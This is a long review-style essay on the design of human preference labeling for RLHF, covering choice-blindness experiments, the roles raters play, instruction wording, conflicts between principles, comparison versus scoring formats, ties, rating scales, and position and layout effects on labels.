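In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people doing an RLHF task for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another option. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and researchers then secretly switched the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

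Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 pairs of AI responses from the data that Bai and colleagues released and picked the better response in each pair. After half of the choices, the participant had to justify the choice on a new page, which showed only one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of those pages, it was the response the participant had rejected. The page also left out the letters A and B, so participants had to rely on memory.

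This produced 200 swaps, and participants reported 18 of them (9%). A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was not the one they had selected. Criticizing the response was not enough. Language models that were not shown which swaps had counted as detected sorted the justifications into four categories. The results then went through a manual check and a second round of review.

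| Category | What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | That the page showed the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Recall | Reasons that matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | Reasons that matched the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Generic | Praise that could apply to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" came from the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

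Participants can notice a swap without reporting it. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants, including nine who described the swap in a questionnaire afterward but did not report it during the task. Some may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or seen no reason to complain to the people paying them. Wu argues that this doesn't matter for RLHF, because a rater who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice.

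That argument would hold if something were swapping raters' choices in normal data collection. In the experiment, the swap came after the participant had chosen. An ordinary project would already have recorded the original choice as the label, and the justification page would not have changed it. The 91% of swaps that went unreported is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Participants who missed a swap may still have had a good reason for their original choice.

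The experiment does show that people monitor their choices weakly and that their later explanations can be poor evidence of why they chose. This matters for projects that check labels by reading raters' justifications. But even the accepted justifications don't prove that participants had changed their minds, because someone shown a list of steps can truthfully praise its clarity while still preferring the other response.

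In 69 of the 111 unreported swaps with a traceable justification, the justification matched the response the participant had actually chosen, although the other response was on the screen. This recall category is evidence that many of the original choices had reasons behind them, but remembering a reason does not make a preference stable. Wu cites earlier work on faces in which swapped choices carried over into later choices, which fits the view that people partly infer their preferences from what they think they chose. Wu's participants did not judge the same pairs again, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their preferences were stable or the swaps changed them.

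In another of Wu's results, participants agreed with the existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, little better than chance. Testing whether unstable preferences explain the low agreement would require asking the same people again.

### Which comparisons fit which view

The case for a preference that exists beforehand is strongest when the responses differ on something the rater already cares about and can check. The simplest example is a sum with one right answer. The case is even stronger for a programmer who has run two pieces of code to solve his own problem than for someone checking a stranger's sum, because the programmer knows what he wanted and has seen what each piece did. His experience is close to the practice and feedback that Plott had in mind.

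A rater is more likely to construct her preference when she has to trade off qualities that have no common scale, especially in a situation she has never faced. Suppose a user's business is failing, and one response is warm while the other is blunt about the debts. The rater probably values both kindness and honesty, but how much of one she would give up for the other may depend on which the instructions mentioned last. Her label can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater would pick one response in 75% of contexts, developers can defensibly treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object when the variation comes from things the model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

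Non-attitudes are most likely when the rater has no reason to prefer either response, as with two polite replies to "hello". If she has to pick one, her choice is recorded the same way as if she had picked the right answer to a sum. If she can mark the preference as weak, as Anthropic allowed in 2022, developers can leave such pairs out.

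## Deciding what a label stands for and instructing raters

A rater choosing between a warm reply and a blunt one to the owner of a failing business could pick the reply she thinks the company behind the chatbot would want, the one she thinks would help the owner more, or the one that fits her own view of how chatbots should treat people. Developers need to know which of these judgments they are asking for before they write instructions, because the same choice means something different in each case.

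### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the three roles extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension approach, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A rater does well if she answers as the designers would have, so designers who disagree with a label are free to overrule it.

A label used as evidence gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

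In the authority role, a label counts because of who the raters are, even if the designers would have decided differently. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor lacks this authority, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to follow their decisions. One objection is that the company hires the raters, writes the questions and counts the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them alone, which shows that a company could bind itself in this way but not that any company has.

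### One borderline response

Suppose a user asks what a line containing a slur means in a famous rap song. One response quotes the line in full. The other replaces most of the slur with asterisks but is otherwise identical. Each role calls for a different instruction for raters, and Coyne's analysis implies different choices at the later steps too. He treats the two kinds of evidence separately.

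| Role | Instruction | Whom to recruit | What counts as an error | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response better fits our policy on offensive language? | People who tend to decide as the designers would | Any choice the designers would not have made | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, which response is more likely to hurt people the word targets? | People with relevant knowledge or experience | A choice that conflicts with the facts | Usually a majority vote |
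| Evidence about a community | Which response would most people here find more offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A wrong guess about what others think | The share choosing each response |
| Authority | As a representative of the public, should the chatbot be able to quote the word? | A random or representative sample | Very little, as long as the view is reasonable | A voting rule that the developers can defend as fair |

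Suppose 100 raters answer and 60 of them favor quoting the slur in full. If the raters are extending the company's policy to new cases, the label is "quote it", and the other 40 have probably misread the policy. If the labels are evidence about a community, the finding is the 60–40 split, which a single label would hide. If they are evidence about harm, the majority could easily be wrong, since the 40 may include most of the raters who have had the slur shouted at them. If the raters have the authority to decide, 60 votes might settle the matter, but a developer could also argue for giving extra weight to the people the slur targets.

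The training method can also favor one of these readings without anyone choosing it. A reward model fitted to all 100 labels learns a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, which preserves the split. If the developers instead train only on the majority label, they discard the 40 dissenting labels.

How developers can check raters' work also depends on the role the labels play. For extension, they can use test questions with answers set by the designers. High agreement between raters is a good sign for both extension and evidence about facts. Neither check suits community evidence or authority, because a divided public should produce divided labels.

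Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. He would treat ratings of factual accuracy as evidence about facts, and ratings of offensiveness as evidence about the community. For tone he favors extension, because no fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He assigns political controversies to authority, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question of who won has a correct answer but thinks the public should decide whether the chatbot gives it. This is the hardest of his recommendations to accept, because if the public voted for refusal, the chatbot would withhold a plain fact from people who asked for it.

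Splitting the task also requires someone to decide how much each judgment should count when, for example, one response is more accurate and the other has a better tone. Coyne acknowledges this, and points out that a single reward score already involves such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

### Mixing the roles

Some roles for preference labels conflict. A company that selects raters for agreeing with its designers can't also claim that those raters speak for the public. Using labels to extend the designers' judgment also usually conflicts with using them as evidence of facts, unless the designers want whatever is true. Evidence and authority are more compatible. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to be right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

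Vague instructions can accidentally mix the roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, her own standards or those of the community. Different raters will then do different jobs. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains the low agreement between raters in many projects.

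He is more worried about companies that describe one role for raters in public and use another in practice. A company might correct raters whenever they disagree with its staff, then say that it deferred to expert or representative raters. If the chatbot then harms someone, the raters appear to share responsibility for decisions they never controlled.

### What construction does to each role

Coyne's distinctions help to show when constructed labels are a problem, although he doesn't discuss such labels himself. In extension, developers write instructions to change what raters choose. If a new paragraph about slurs moves the labels closer to company policy, it has worked as intended. The only harmful influences are those the designers didn't intend, such as a habit of picking whichever response comes first.

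The same paragraph could ruin labels meant as evidence. If it warns that slurs cause serious harm, and raters then report that quoting the slur is harmful, the developers have mostly learned what they wrote. Hiring more raters doesn't solve this, because extra votes average out independent errors but not a bias that the instructions give every rater.

When raters act in the authority role, it matters less whether they had a preference before they were asked. Jurors aren't supposed to have a view of the case before the trial, and their verdict still counts. But if developers can get either result by rewording the question, they are making the decision themselves. A mayor who knows that voters will agree both to "protect the park" and to "build homes on unused land" can decide the outcome by choosing which wording goes on the ballot.

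### Survey research and content moderation

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF resembles both survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. They focus on how companies select and instruct raters.

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF practice, judged as survey research, falls well short of that field's standards. The weaknesses include how developers check that a question measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), define whom the raters are supposed to represent, combine the answers, and interpret the result. The paper also treats RLHF as content moderation, with rules so deep in the system that outsiders have trouble examining them. Companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behavior, then filter out their disagreements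 or reduce them to one answer. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that the result reflects a narrow set of values rather than what people in general prefer.

They base part of this on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (published documents about a model's testing and risks). They trace how the company's stated reasons for its designs changed from 2017 to the present. They judge that OpenAI discloses too little for outsiders to assess how well its products serve people with different values. This fits Chalkidis's finding that disclosure declined across several companies.

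The two comparisons lead to opposite advice about instructions, because survey researchers try not to suggest an answer, while content moderators' manuals are meant to supply one. A detailed instruction is therefore not always a survey error. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. A company that says this hasn't promised a representative sample, but survey standards apply fully when a company presents the same kind of labels as "human values".

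### What OpenAI and Anthropic told their raters

OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put those two first in the final evaluation. The developers explained that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training the model to refuse requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

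Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note to get out of work. One response writes a convincing note, and the other declines and explains how to ask for a day off. A careful rater would probably choose the note under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions. Both choices would correctly follow what OpenAI asked, so the labels are constructed but not arbitrary. OpenAI did not report how many real comparisons would have changed under the other instructions.

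OpenAI also told raters to make an exception and prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, raters were to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. These instructions are considerably more precise than "pick the better one", but raters still have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean.

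Some instructions to raters may have noticeably affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The developers suspected that the model hedged so much partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since a rater following that instruction has a reason to choose the more cautious of two answers even when the outcome is obvious.

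Anthropic's 2022 project nominally did the opposite, leaving raters largely to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne therefore classes it as evidence and InstructGPT as extension. But the appendix to Bai and colleagues' paper shows that Anthropic gave more guidance than this suggests. In a page of expanded instructions, it told raters that the AI should be polite and helpful in the way a friend or an expert would be, and that they should never reward it for a false statement. In one example, a user asks how much a flight costs. Anthropic called a response that invented an exact price "terrible". It praised one that admitted having no internet access but estimated a few hundred dollars, and rated it above a bare refusal. The company was also in daily contact with a selected group of raters and discussed difficult cases with them.

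For the harmlessness data, Anthropic asked raters to provoke the AI into bad behavior and pick the more harmful of two responses. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored about 50%, so training on helpfulness labels had led the models to favor responses that the harmlessness raters marked as harmful. The two groups of raters also held different kinds of conversation, so the instructions to choose "helpful" or "harmful" don't account for the whole difference.

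Raters didn't always follow Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful and warned them that the AI often made up websites, yet they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected raters to do much fact-checking. A made-up link can look useful to a rater who doesn't click on it, so the warning has little effect on raters who don't check.

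Survey researchers would have expected some of these problems. In a short course, AAPOR (2026), the American association of public opinion researchers, advises developers to avoid ambiguous terms, test instructions in advance and put definitions on the screen instead of behind a link. It also warns against double-barreled questions, which ask about two things at once. Anthropic's request for the more "helpful and honest" response is an example, because a rater who finds one response more helpful and the other more honest can give only one answer.

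### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Developers can instruct raters to apply a common standard or to give their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They consider neither better in general, but urge developers to choose one deliberately, because otherwise the labels will neither capture a range of beliefs nor consistently reflect a single one.

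Descriptive instructions can show where people agree and disagree. A study in eight countries, for example, found wide differences in how harmful people considered sexually explicit language, but not in how they judged support for mass murder. The main difficulty is cost, because a representative picture of opinion requires dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item, and most projects have only a few. It is also hard to tell a difference of opinion from a mistake, because the instructions define no right answer.

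Prescriptive instructions are useful to a company that needs its system to behave consistently. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can fix either problem. Outsiders who can get the guidelines can also criticize specific rules. But someone has to write the guidelines, decide whose beliefs they will reflect and train raters to use them. Facebook's rules for its moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

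Röttger and colleagues tested how much the choice of instructions matters. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered according to their personal feelings. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech.

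| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control: short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction is large here because most labels fell into the same category. The figures imply that the descriptive group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, so its 73.9% agreement is a modest improvement.

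The control group was asked to judge objectively, by applying a standard, but its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their own feelings did. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Raters given a definition with little detail seem to have filled it in with their own views, which supports Coyne's suspicion about instructions that merely name "helpful" and "harmless".

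High agreement in the prescriptive group shows that the guidelines worked, not that the posts were hateful. The experiment was also small and asked raters for yes-or-no judgments of short posts. Choosing between two long answers about a failing business involves many more considerations, so guidelines may increase agreement less for preference labels.

Prescriptive instructions suit extension, and descriptive instructions suit evidence about a community. An authority project could also use descriptive instructions, because it needs the representatives' own views. Evidence about facts doesn't fit either type of instruction well, since a doctor judging whether a dose is safe is expressing neither a feeling nor a company's policy.

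### When written principles conflict or run out

Even a long set of principles leaves raters some choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measures how much discretion raters have. It borrows the term from law, where discretion is the freedom a judge has when the law doesn't settle a case.

Each pair of responses falls into one of three classes, depending on which response, if either, each principle favors on its own. The principles reach a consensus if at least one favors a response and none favors the other. They conflict if they favor different responses. They are indifferent if none favors either.

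Three possible principles are being helpful, avoiding harm and referring to experts. The sleep plan, which is longer and suggests seeing a clinician, does better than the single sentence on two of them. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, one response is "take an aspirin" and the other is "see a doctor".

| Response A | Response B | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
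| Sleep plan | Single sentence | A | Neither | A | Consensus on A |
| "Take an aspirin" | "See a doctor" | A | Neither | B | Conflict |
| Polite reply to "hello" | Another polite reply | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

A rater needs no discretion to choose the sleep plan. In the aspirin case, she has to decide which principle matters more. She can't use the principles to choose between the two greetings.

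The result depends on the list of principles as well as the responses. If the developers add "be brief", that principle favors the single sentence, and the consensus on the sleep plan becomes a conflict. Buyl and colleagues expect this to happen often. Adding principles leaves fewer cases undecided but probably also creates more conflicts.

They then measure how raters use their discretion:

- **Arbitrariness** is how often raters go against a consensus. If they chose the single sentence in 29 of 100 cases like the sleep example, it would be 29%.
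- **Supremacy** is how often one principle wins when it conflicts with another. If raters chose the aspirin in 70 of 100 such cases, helpfulness would have a supremacy of 70% over referring to experts.
- **Priority** turns these results into a ranking, using the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of responses. A supremacy of 70% corresponds to a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.
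- **Discrepancy** compares two such rankings. It is the share of pairs of principles that they put in opposite orders, so 0% means identical rankings and 100% means reversed ones.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither came with a complete list of principles, so they used 21 from a project in which members of the public helped write rules for a chatbot. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favored.

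The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. In cases of consensus, raters went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the Peking data, raters went against it 14.4% of the time when choosing the better response overall, 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one and 14.0% when choosing the safer one.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for these choices. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them. Some may have been careless, but others may have cared about something the list left out, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the pairs. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had defined the consensus. Anthropic's raters had also been picking the more harmful response, so the "preferred" response in that data is the one they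 passed over. Raters sided with the consensus about 71% of the time, far more often than chance, so the labels clearly reflect something that the principles also capture.

When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the ones that most often prevailed were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed every time. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. Buyl and colleagues think fundamental rights such as free expression should rank higher, but note that the low rank of helpfulness fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

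The Peking data, which include separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety, give direct evidence that the question affects the labels. The ranking of principles implied by the overall labels had a discrepancy of 25.6% with the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% with the safety ranking. Asking for the "safer" response instead of the "better" one therefore reversed the order of nearly a third of the pairs of principles. This is a desirable result if the question was meant to draw out safety, but it also means that developers can't infer an order of values from the labels without knowing what the raters were asked.

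Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on the human labels copied the raters' priorities fairly well, with discrepancies of 14% to 21%, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. On Anthropic's data, one language model's discrepancy rose from 69.0% to 71.2% during this training, and the other's rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. The researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between two given responses. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write responses, not to judge them, so the test may understate what the models learned.

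Buyl and colleagues object more broadly that raters have the discretion of judges without the same accountability. Judges explain their decisions and a higher court can overturn them, while raters only click on A or B. They call for datasets that record how raters weighed the principles and why. Such records would help, although the choice blindness experiment suggests that explanations written after choosing may be unreliable.

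### Whether better guidelines can close the gap

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that raters would have to interpret the principles even if developers wrote them perfectly. A clear principle can still leave open which details of a case matter, how broadly it applies and how much weight it has against other principles. Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and relies on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. According to Gadamer, people work out what a rule requires by considering the case in front of them, rather than first understanding the rule and then applying it mechanically.

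On this view, every label, even an easy one, involves interpretation. The sleep plan wins on "be helpful" only because someone decided that extra steps are a help rather than a nuisance. Adding rules doesn't remove the need for these decisions, because each new rule must also be interpreted. Razeghi warns that a company can therefore train a model on labels that appear to follow its principles when the raters decided what those principles meant.

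People can interpret a rule and still nearly always agree on what it means. A restaurant with a "no dogs" sign may have to decide whether to admit a guide dog, and perhaps a puppy in a handbag, but most cases will involve ordinary dogs that the rule clearly covers. The restaurant can then add a line about guide dogs. Adding detail to guidelines similarly reduced disagreement about hate speech, which averaged 27.5% among raters who had only a short definition and 6.3% among those with full guidelines.

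Röttger and colleagues would accept part of Razeghi's argument. They write that guidelines inevitably have gaps, which raters must fill with their own judgment, and that biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. Razeghi wants to keep rules but give interpretation more structure. They still disagree about how many cases guidelines can settle in practice, and the answer probably differs by subject. Rules can settle nearly every case of invented web links, but probably can't do the same for how blunt to be with a frightened business owner.

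Better guidelines also move decisions from the raters to the people who write the rules. That is their purpose when raters are meant to extend the developers' own judgment. When raters are meant to provide evidence or exercise authority of their own, this can be a loss, because the labels then contain less of what the raters know or want. The same applies if developers give the written criteria to an AI judge, which also has to interpret them.

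Developers could at least find out which rules decide the most labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 proposal for collecting data under written guidelines, points out that raters usually keep no record of the guideline behind each label, and recommends storing the two together. The record for the fake doctor's note would then include both the rater's choice and the rule she applied. If OpenAI later changed its order of priorities, it could find the labels that depended on the old order and collect them again.

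## Designing the question and the screen

Two raters with identical guidelines can produce different labels if one compares a pair of responses and the other scores each response alone. Developers also decide whether raters may declare a tie, how many points the scale has, what appears on the screen and in what order, and whether raters must give a reason.

### Comparing two responses or scoring one

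Comparisons work well when nobody has a clear idea of a perfect answer. A rater may not know whether a Shakespearean poem about roses deserves 5 or 6 out of 7, but she can say which of two poems she likes better. Unlike comparisons, scores show whether either poem is any good. Developers can also train a reward model to predict scores directly, without the Bradley-Terry formula.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first study to compare the two formats directly for training language models. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen raters scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined the answers of three raters per item, turned the scores into comparisons (a 5 beats a 4), and found that the two formats gave different results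 for 59% of pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Outright reversals were fairly rare, and ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of the remaining difference between the formats. Counting a tie against a winner as half a match, the combined answers from the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time, while a single rater agreed with the combined answer of three others 62.7% of the time when all four made comparisons. Two combined answers should agree more often than a combined answer and a single one, so the format may still have had some effect. But different people used each format, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the format from differences between the raters.

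Some raters' explanations suggest that they looked for different things when comparing responses than when scoring them. In one case, raters making comparisons preferred a dense response because the other was dull, while raters giving scores marked the same response down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with the denser response getting the higher score, so the examples don't establish that either format generally favors dense responses.

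The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new requests. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, in both formats. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

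| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The model trained on comparisons led only when people judged by comparing. When they judged by scoring, it trailed by 0.7 points, a gap too small to mean much with 553 requests. A developer would have concluded that the two formats train equally good models after testing only with scores, but that comparisons are clearly better after testing only with comparisons.

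*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia study, reached a more reassuring conclusion. The same raters scored both responses in a pair on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. Their preferences correlated strongly with the differences in helpfulness scores (0.90, where 1 is perfect), though raters may partly have been staying consistent with scores they had just given. Comparing responses also brought out differences that scoring missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

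Wang and colleagues at Nvidia tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is supposed to be better. The best model trained on scores reached 93.0 out of 100, and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7. Training on scores first and comparisons afterward raised the result to 93.7. They concluded that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses everything the raters recorded, and that the two formats contain complementary information.

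Both findings can be true, because labels may differ on many individual pairs and still train reward models of similar overall quality. This is especially so if the labels differ mostly on close calls, many of which the Nvidia team removed before training. Equal scores on RewardBench also don't show that two reward models prefer the same responses. Better evidence of distortion would be that changing the format reverses the winner more often than changing the group of raters while keeping the same format.

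### Ties and forced choices

Nvidia's raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look harder at small differences. *DesignPref* (2025), a dataset of designers' preferences between screen designs, left out the neutral option for a similar reason. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) offered a tie but told raters to use it "very, very rarely".

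A rater who has to choose between equally good responses needs a tiebreaker, and developers may supply one. Nvidia's guidelines told raters to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. This is a sensible way to discourage padding, but a label decided by the rule reflects Nvidia's preference for brevity rather than the rater's own preference. Some raters wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equal, even though they had to pick one on the screen.

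A tie option means raters don't have to choose between responses they consider equal, but it also lets them avoid difficult comparisons. Raters for Bansal and colleagues called 31% of pairs equal, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss can't use ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends Bradley-Terry to include them and reports benefits, but its tests included no real human preference data with ties.

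Developers also have to work out what a tie means. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) analyzed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Ties were about 37% more likely than usual on the easiest requests and about 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. If two chatbots name the capital of France correctly, the tie shows that the question was easy, not that the chatbots are equally capable.

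A tie can also mean that both responses are bad. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI responses in several languages, people picked a winner in 53% of the cases where they found invented content in both responses. An AI judge picked a winner in 87% of those cases. With separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad", developers could at least see which kind of tie they have.

Requiring raters to pick a winner has probably distorted the labels if they choose between near-equal responses by length or position, or reverse their choice about half the time when they see the same pair again. If raters are overusing a tie option, the number of ties will depend more on the rater than on the responses.

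### How many points on the scale

Comparisons can record how much better a response is. Nvidia's scale had three levels on each side: slightly better, better and much better. The most successful way of using them in training was to multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, m, which was 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × ln P(the response the rater chose)

If the reward model gives the sleep plan a 73% chance of winning, the loss is 0.31 when the rater finds it slightly better and 0.94 when she finds it much better, so a "much better" label counts as much as three slight preferences. Weighting the loss by preference strength raised the RewardBench result for models trained only on comparisons from 91.5 to 92.7. A different formula, which required a wider gap in scores for stronger preferences, did no better than ignoring strength.

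Multiplying by 1, 2 and 3 treats the steps on the scale as equal, which nobody has shown. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset. Preference strength was only slightly informative there. When some raters expressed stronger preferences, another rater was 3.65 percentage points more likely to take the same side.

People also seem to repeat strong preferences more reliably than weak ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people judged the same 75 pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again for 74% of the pairs where they had first found one much better, and for 59% of those where they had found one slightly better. With so few judgments, the gap could be partly luck. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models.

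The meaning of "much better" depends on the guidelines too. Nvidia told raters to choose it whenever one answer was correct and the other wasn't, regardless of how strongly they felt, so the recorded strength of a preference partly reflects how serious Nvidia considers an error.

A rating scale with more points can preserve useful information. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced a model's toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. But finer scales can also require distinctions that raters can't make consistently. This happens with AI raters too. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), their agreement with human labels of political leaning, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.58 on a three-point scale to 0.48 on a 21-point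 scale.

A scale isn't working well if raters use only part of it. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above the midpoint, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. This helps explain why 41% of pairs tied when the researchers compared the two responses' scores.

### Position, order and layout

The order in which responses appear may affect which one raters prefer. Nvidia's raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the difference was especially noticeable among slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favored whichever response they read last.

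Developers can tell a preference for a response from a preference for its position by swapping the responses. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the positions reversed, and people's choices were over 90% consistent. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where positions were random, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Individual raters could still have opposite habits that cancel out, but the even split rules out a large overall bias toward either position.

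AI judges often do worse. On the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) instead favored the first response. When shown each pair in both orders, they chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in only 4.2%.

What a rater has just read can also affect their next ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that after several highly subjective texts, one rater noticed that the next ones seemed more objective than they otherwise might have. This is only one rater's impression, but it resembles the effect of recent considerations on survey answers.

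The best evidence on layout comes from Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 raters in the United States to five versions of a labeling task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. In each version, three raters judged each of the same 3,000 Twitter posts, using the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Version | Arrangement | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
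|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per post, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per post, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All posts for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All posts for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Version D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than version A. Kern and colleagues suspect that A is the most common arrangement in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters using A may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the labels together may have exaggerated the difference between the labels. The "hate speech" button always came first, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order. Boredom may have affected the second round in D and E.

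The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version, using BERT, an older language model often used for classification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored between 0.75 and 0.84 when predicting hate speech in new posts and between 0.68 and 0.90 for offensive language. Models trained on two batches of labels from the same version would also have disagreed somewhat. The experiment did not measure how much, so the differences between the labels are stronger evidence than the differences between the models.

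The version of the screen used to collect the test labels affected one measure of accuracy more than the version used to collect the training labels. A developer could therefore misjudge a model because of the screen used to collect the test data. Kern and colleagues found no version clearly best, and they recommend using more than one within a project. Their raters classified posts instead of comparing responses, so the percentages don't carry over to preference labels. But survey researchers have found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones, which suggests that screen design probably affects preference labels too.

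### Extra information and written reasons

The way responses are displayed can also affect a rater's choice. Language models often mark headings and tables with symbols, which a chatbot's screen turns into formatting. Nvidia asked its supplier to show raters the formatted version. Otherwise, the sleep plan would have appeared cluttered with symbols, and a rater might have preferred the single sentence.

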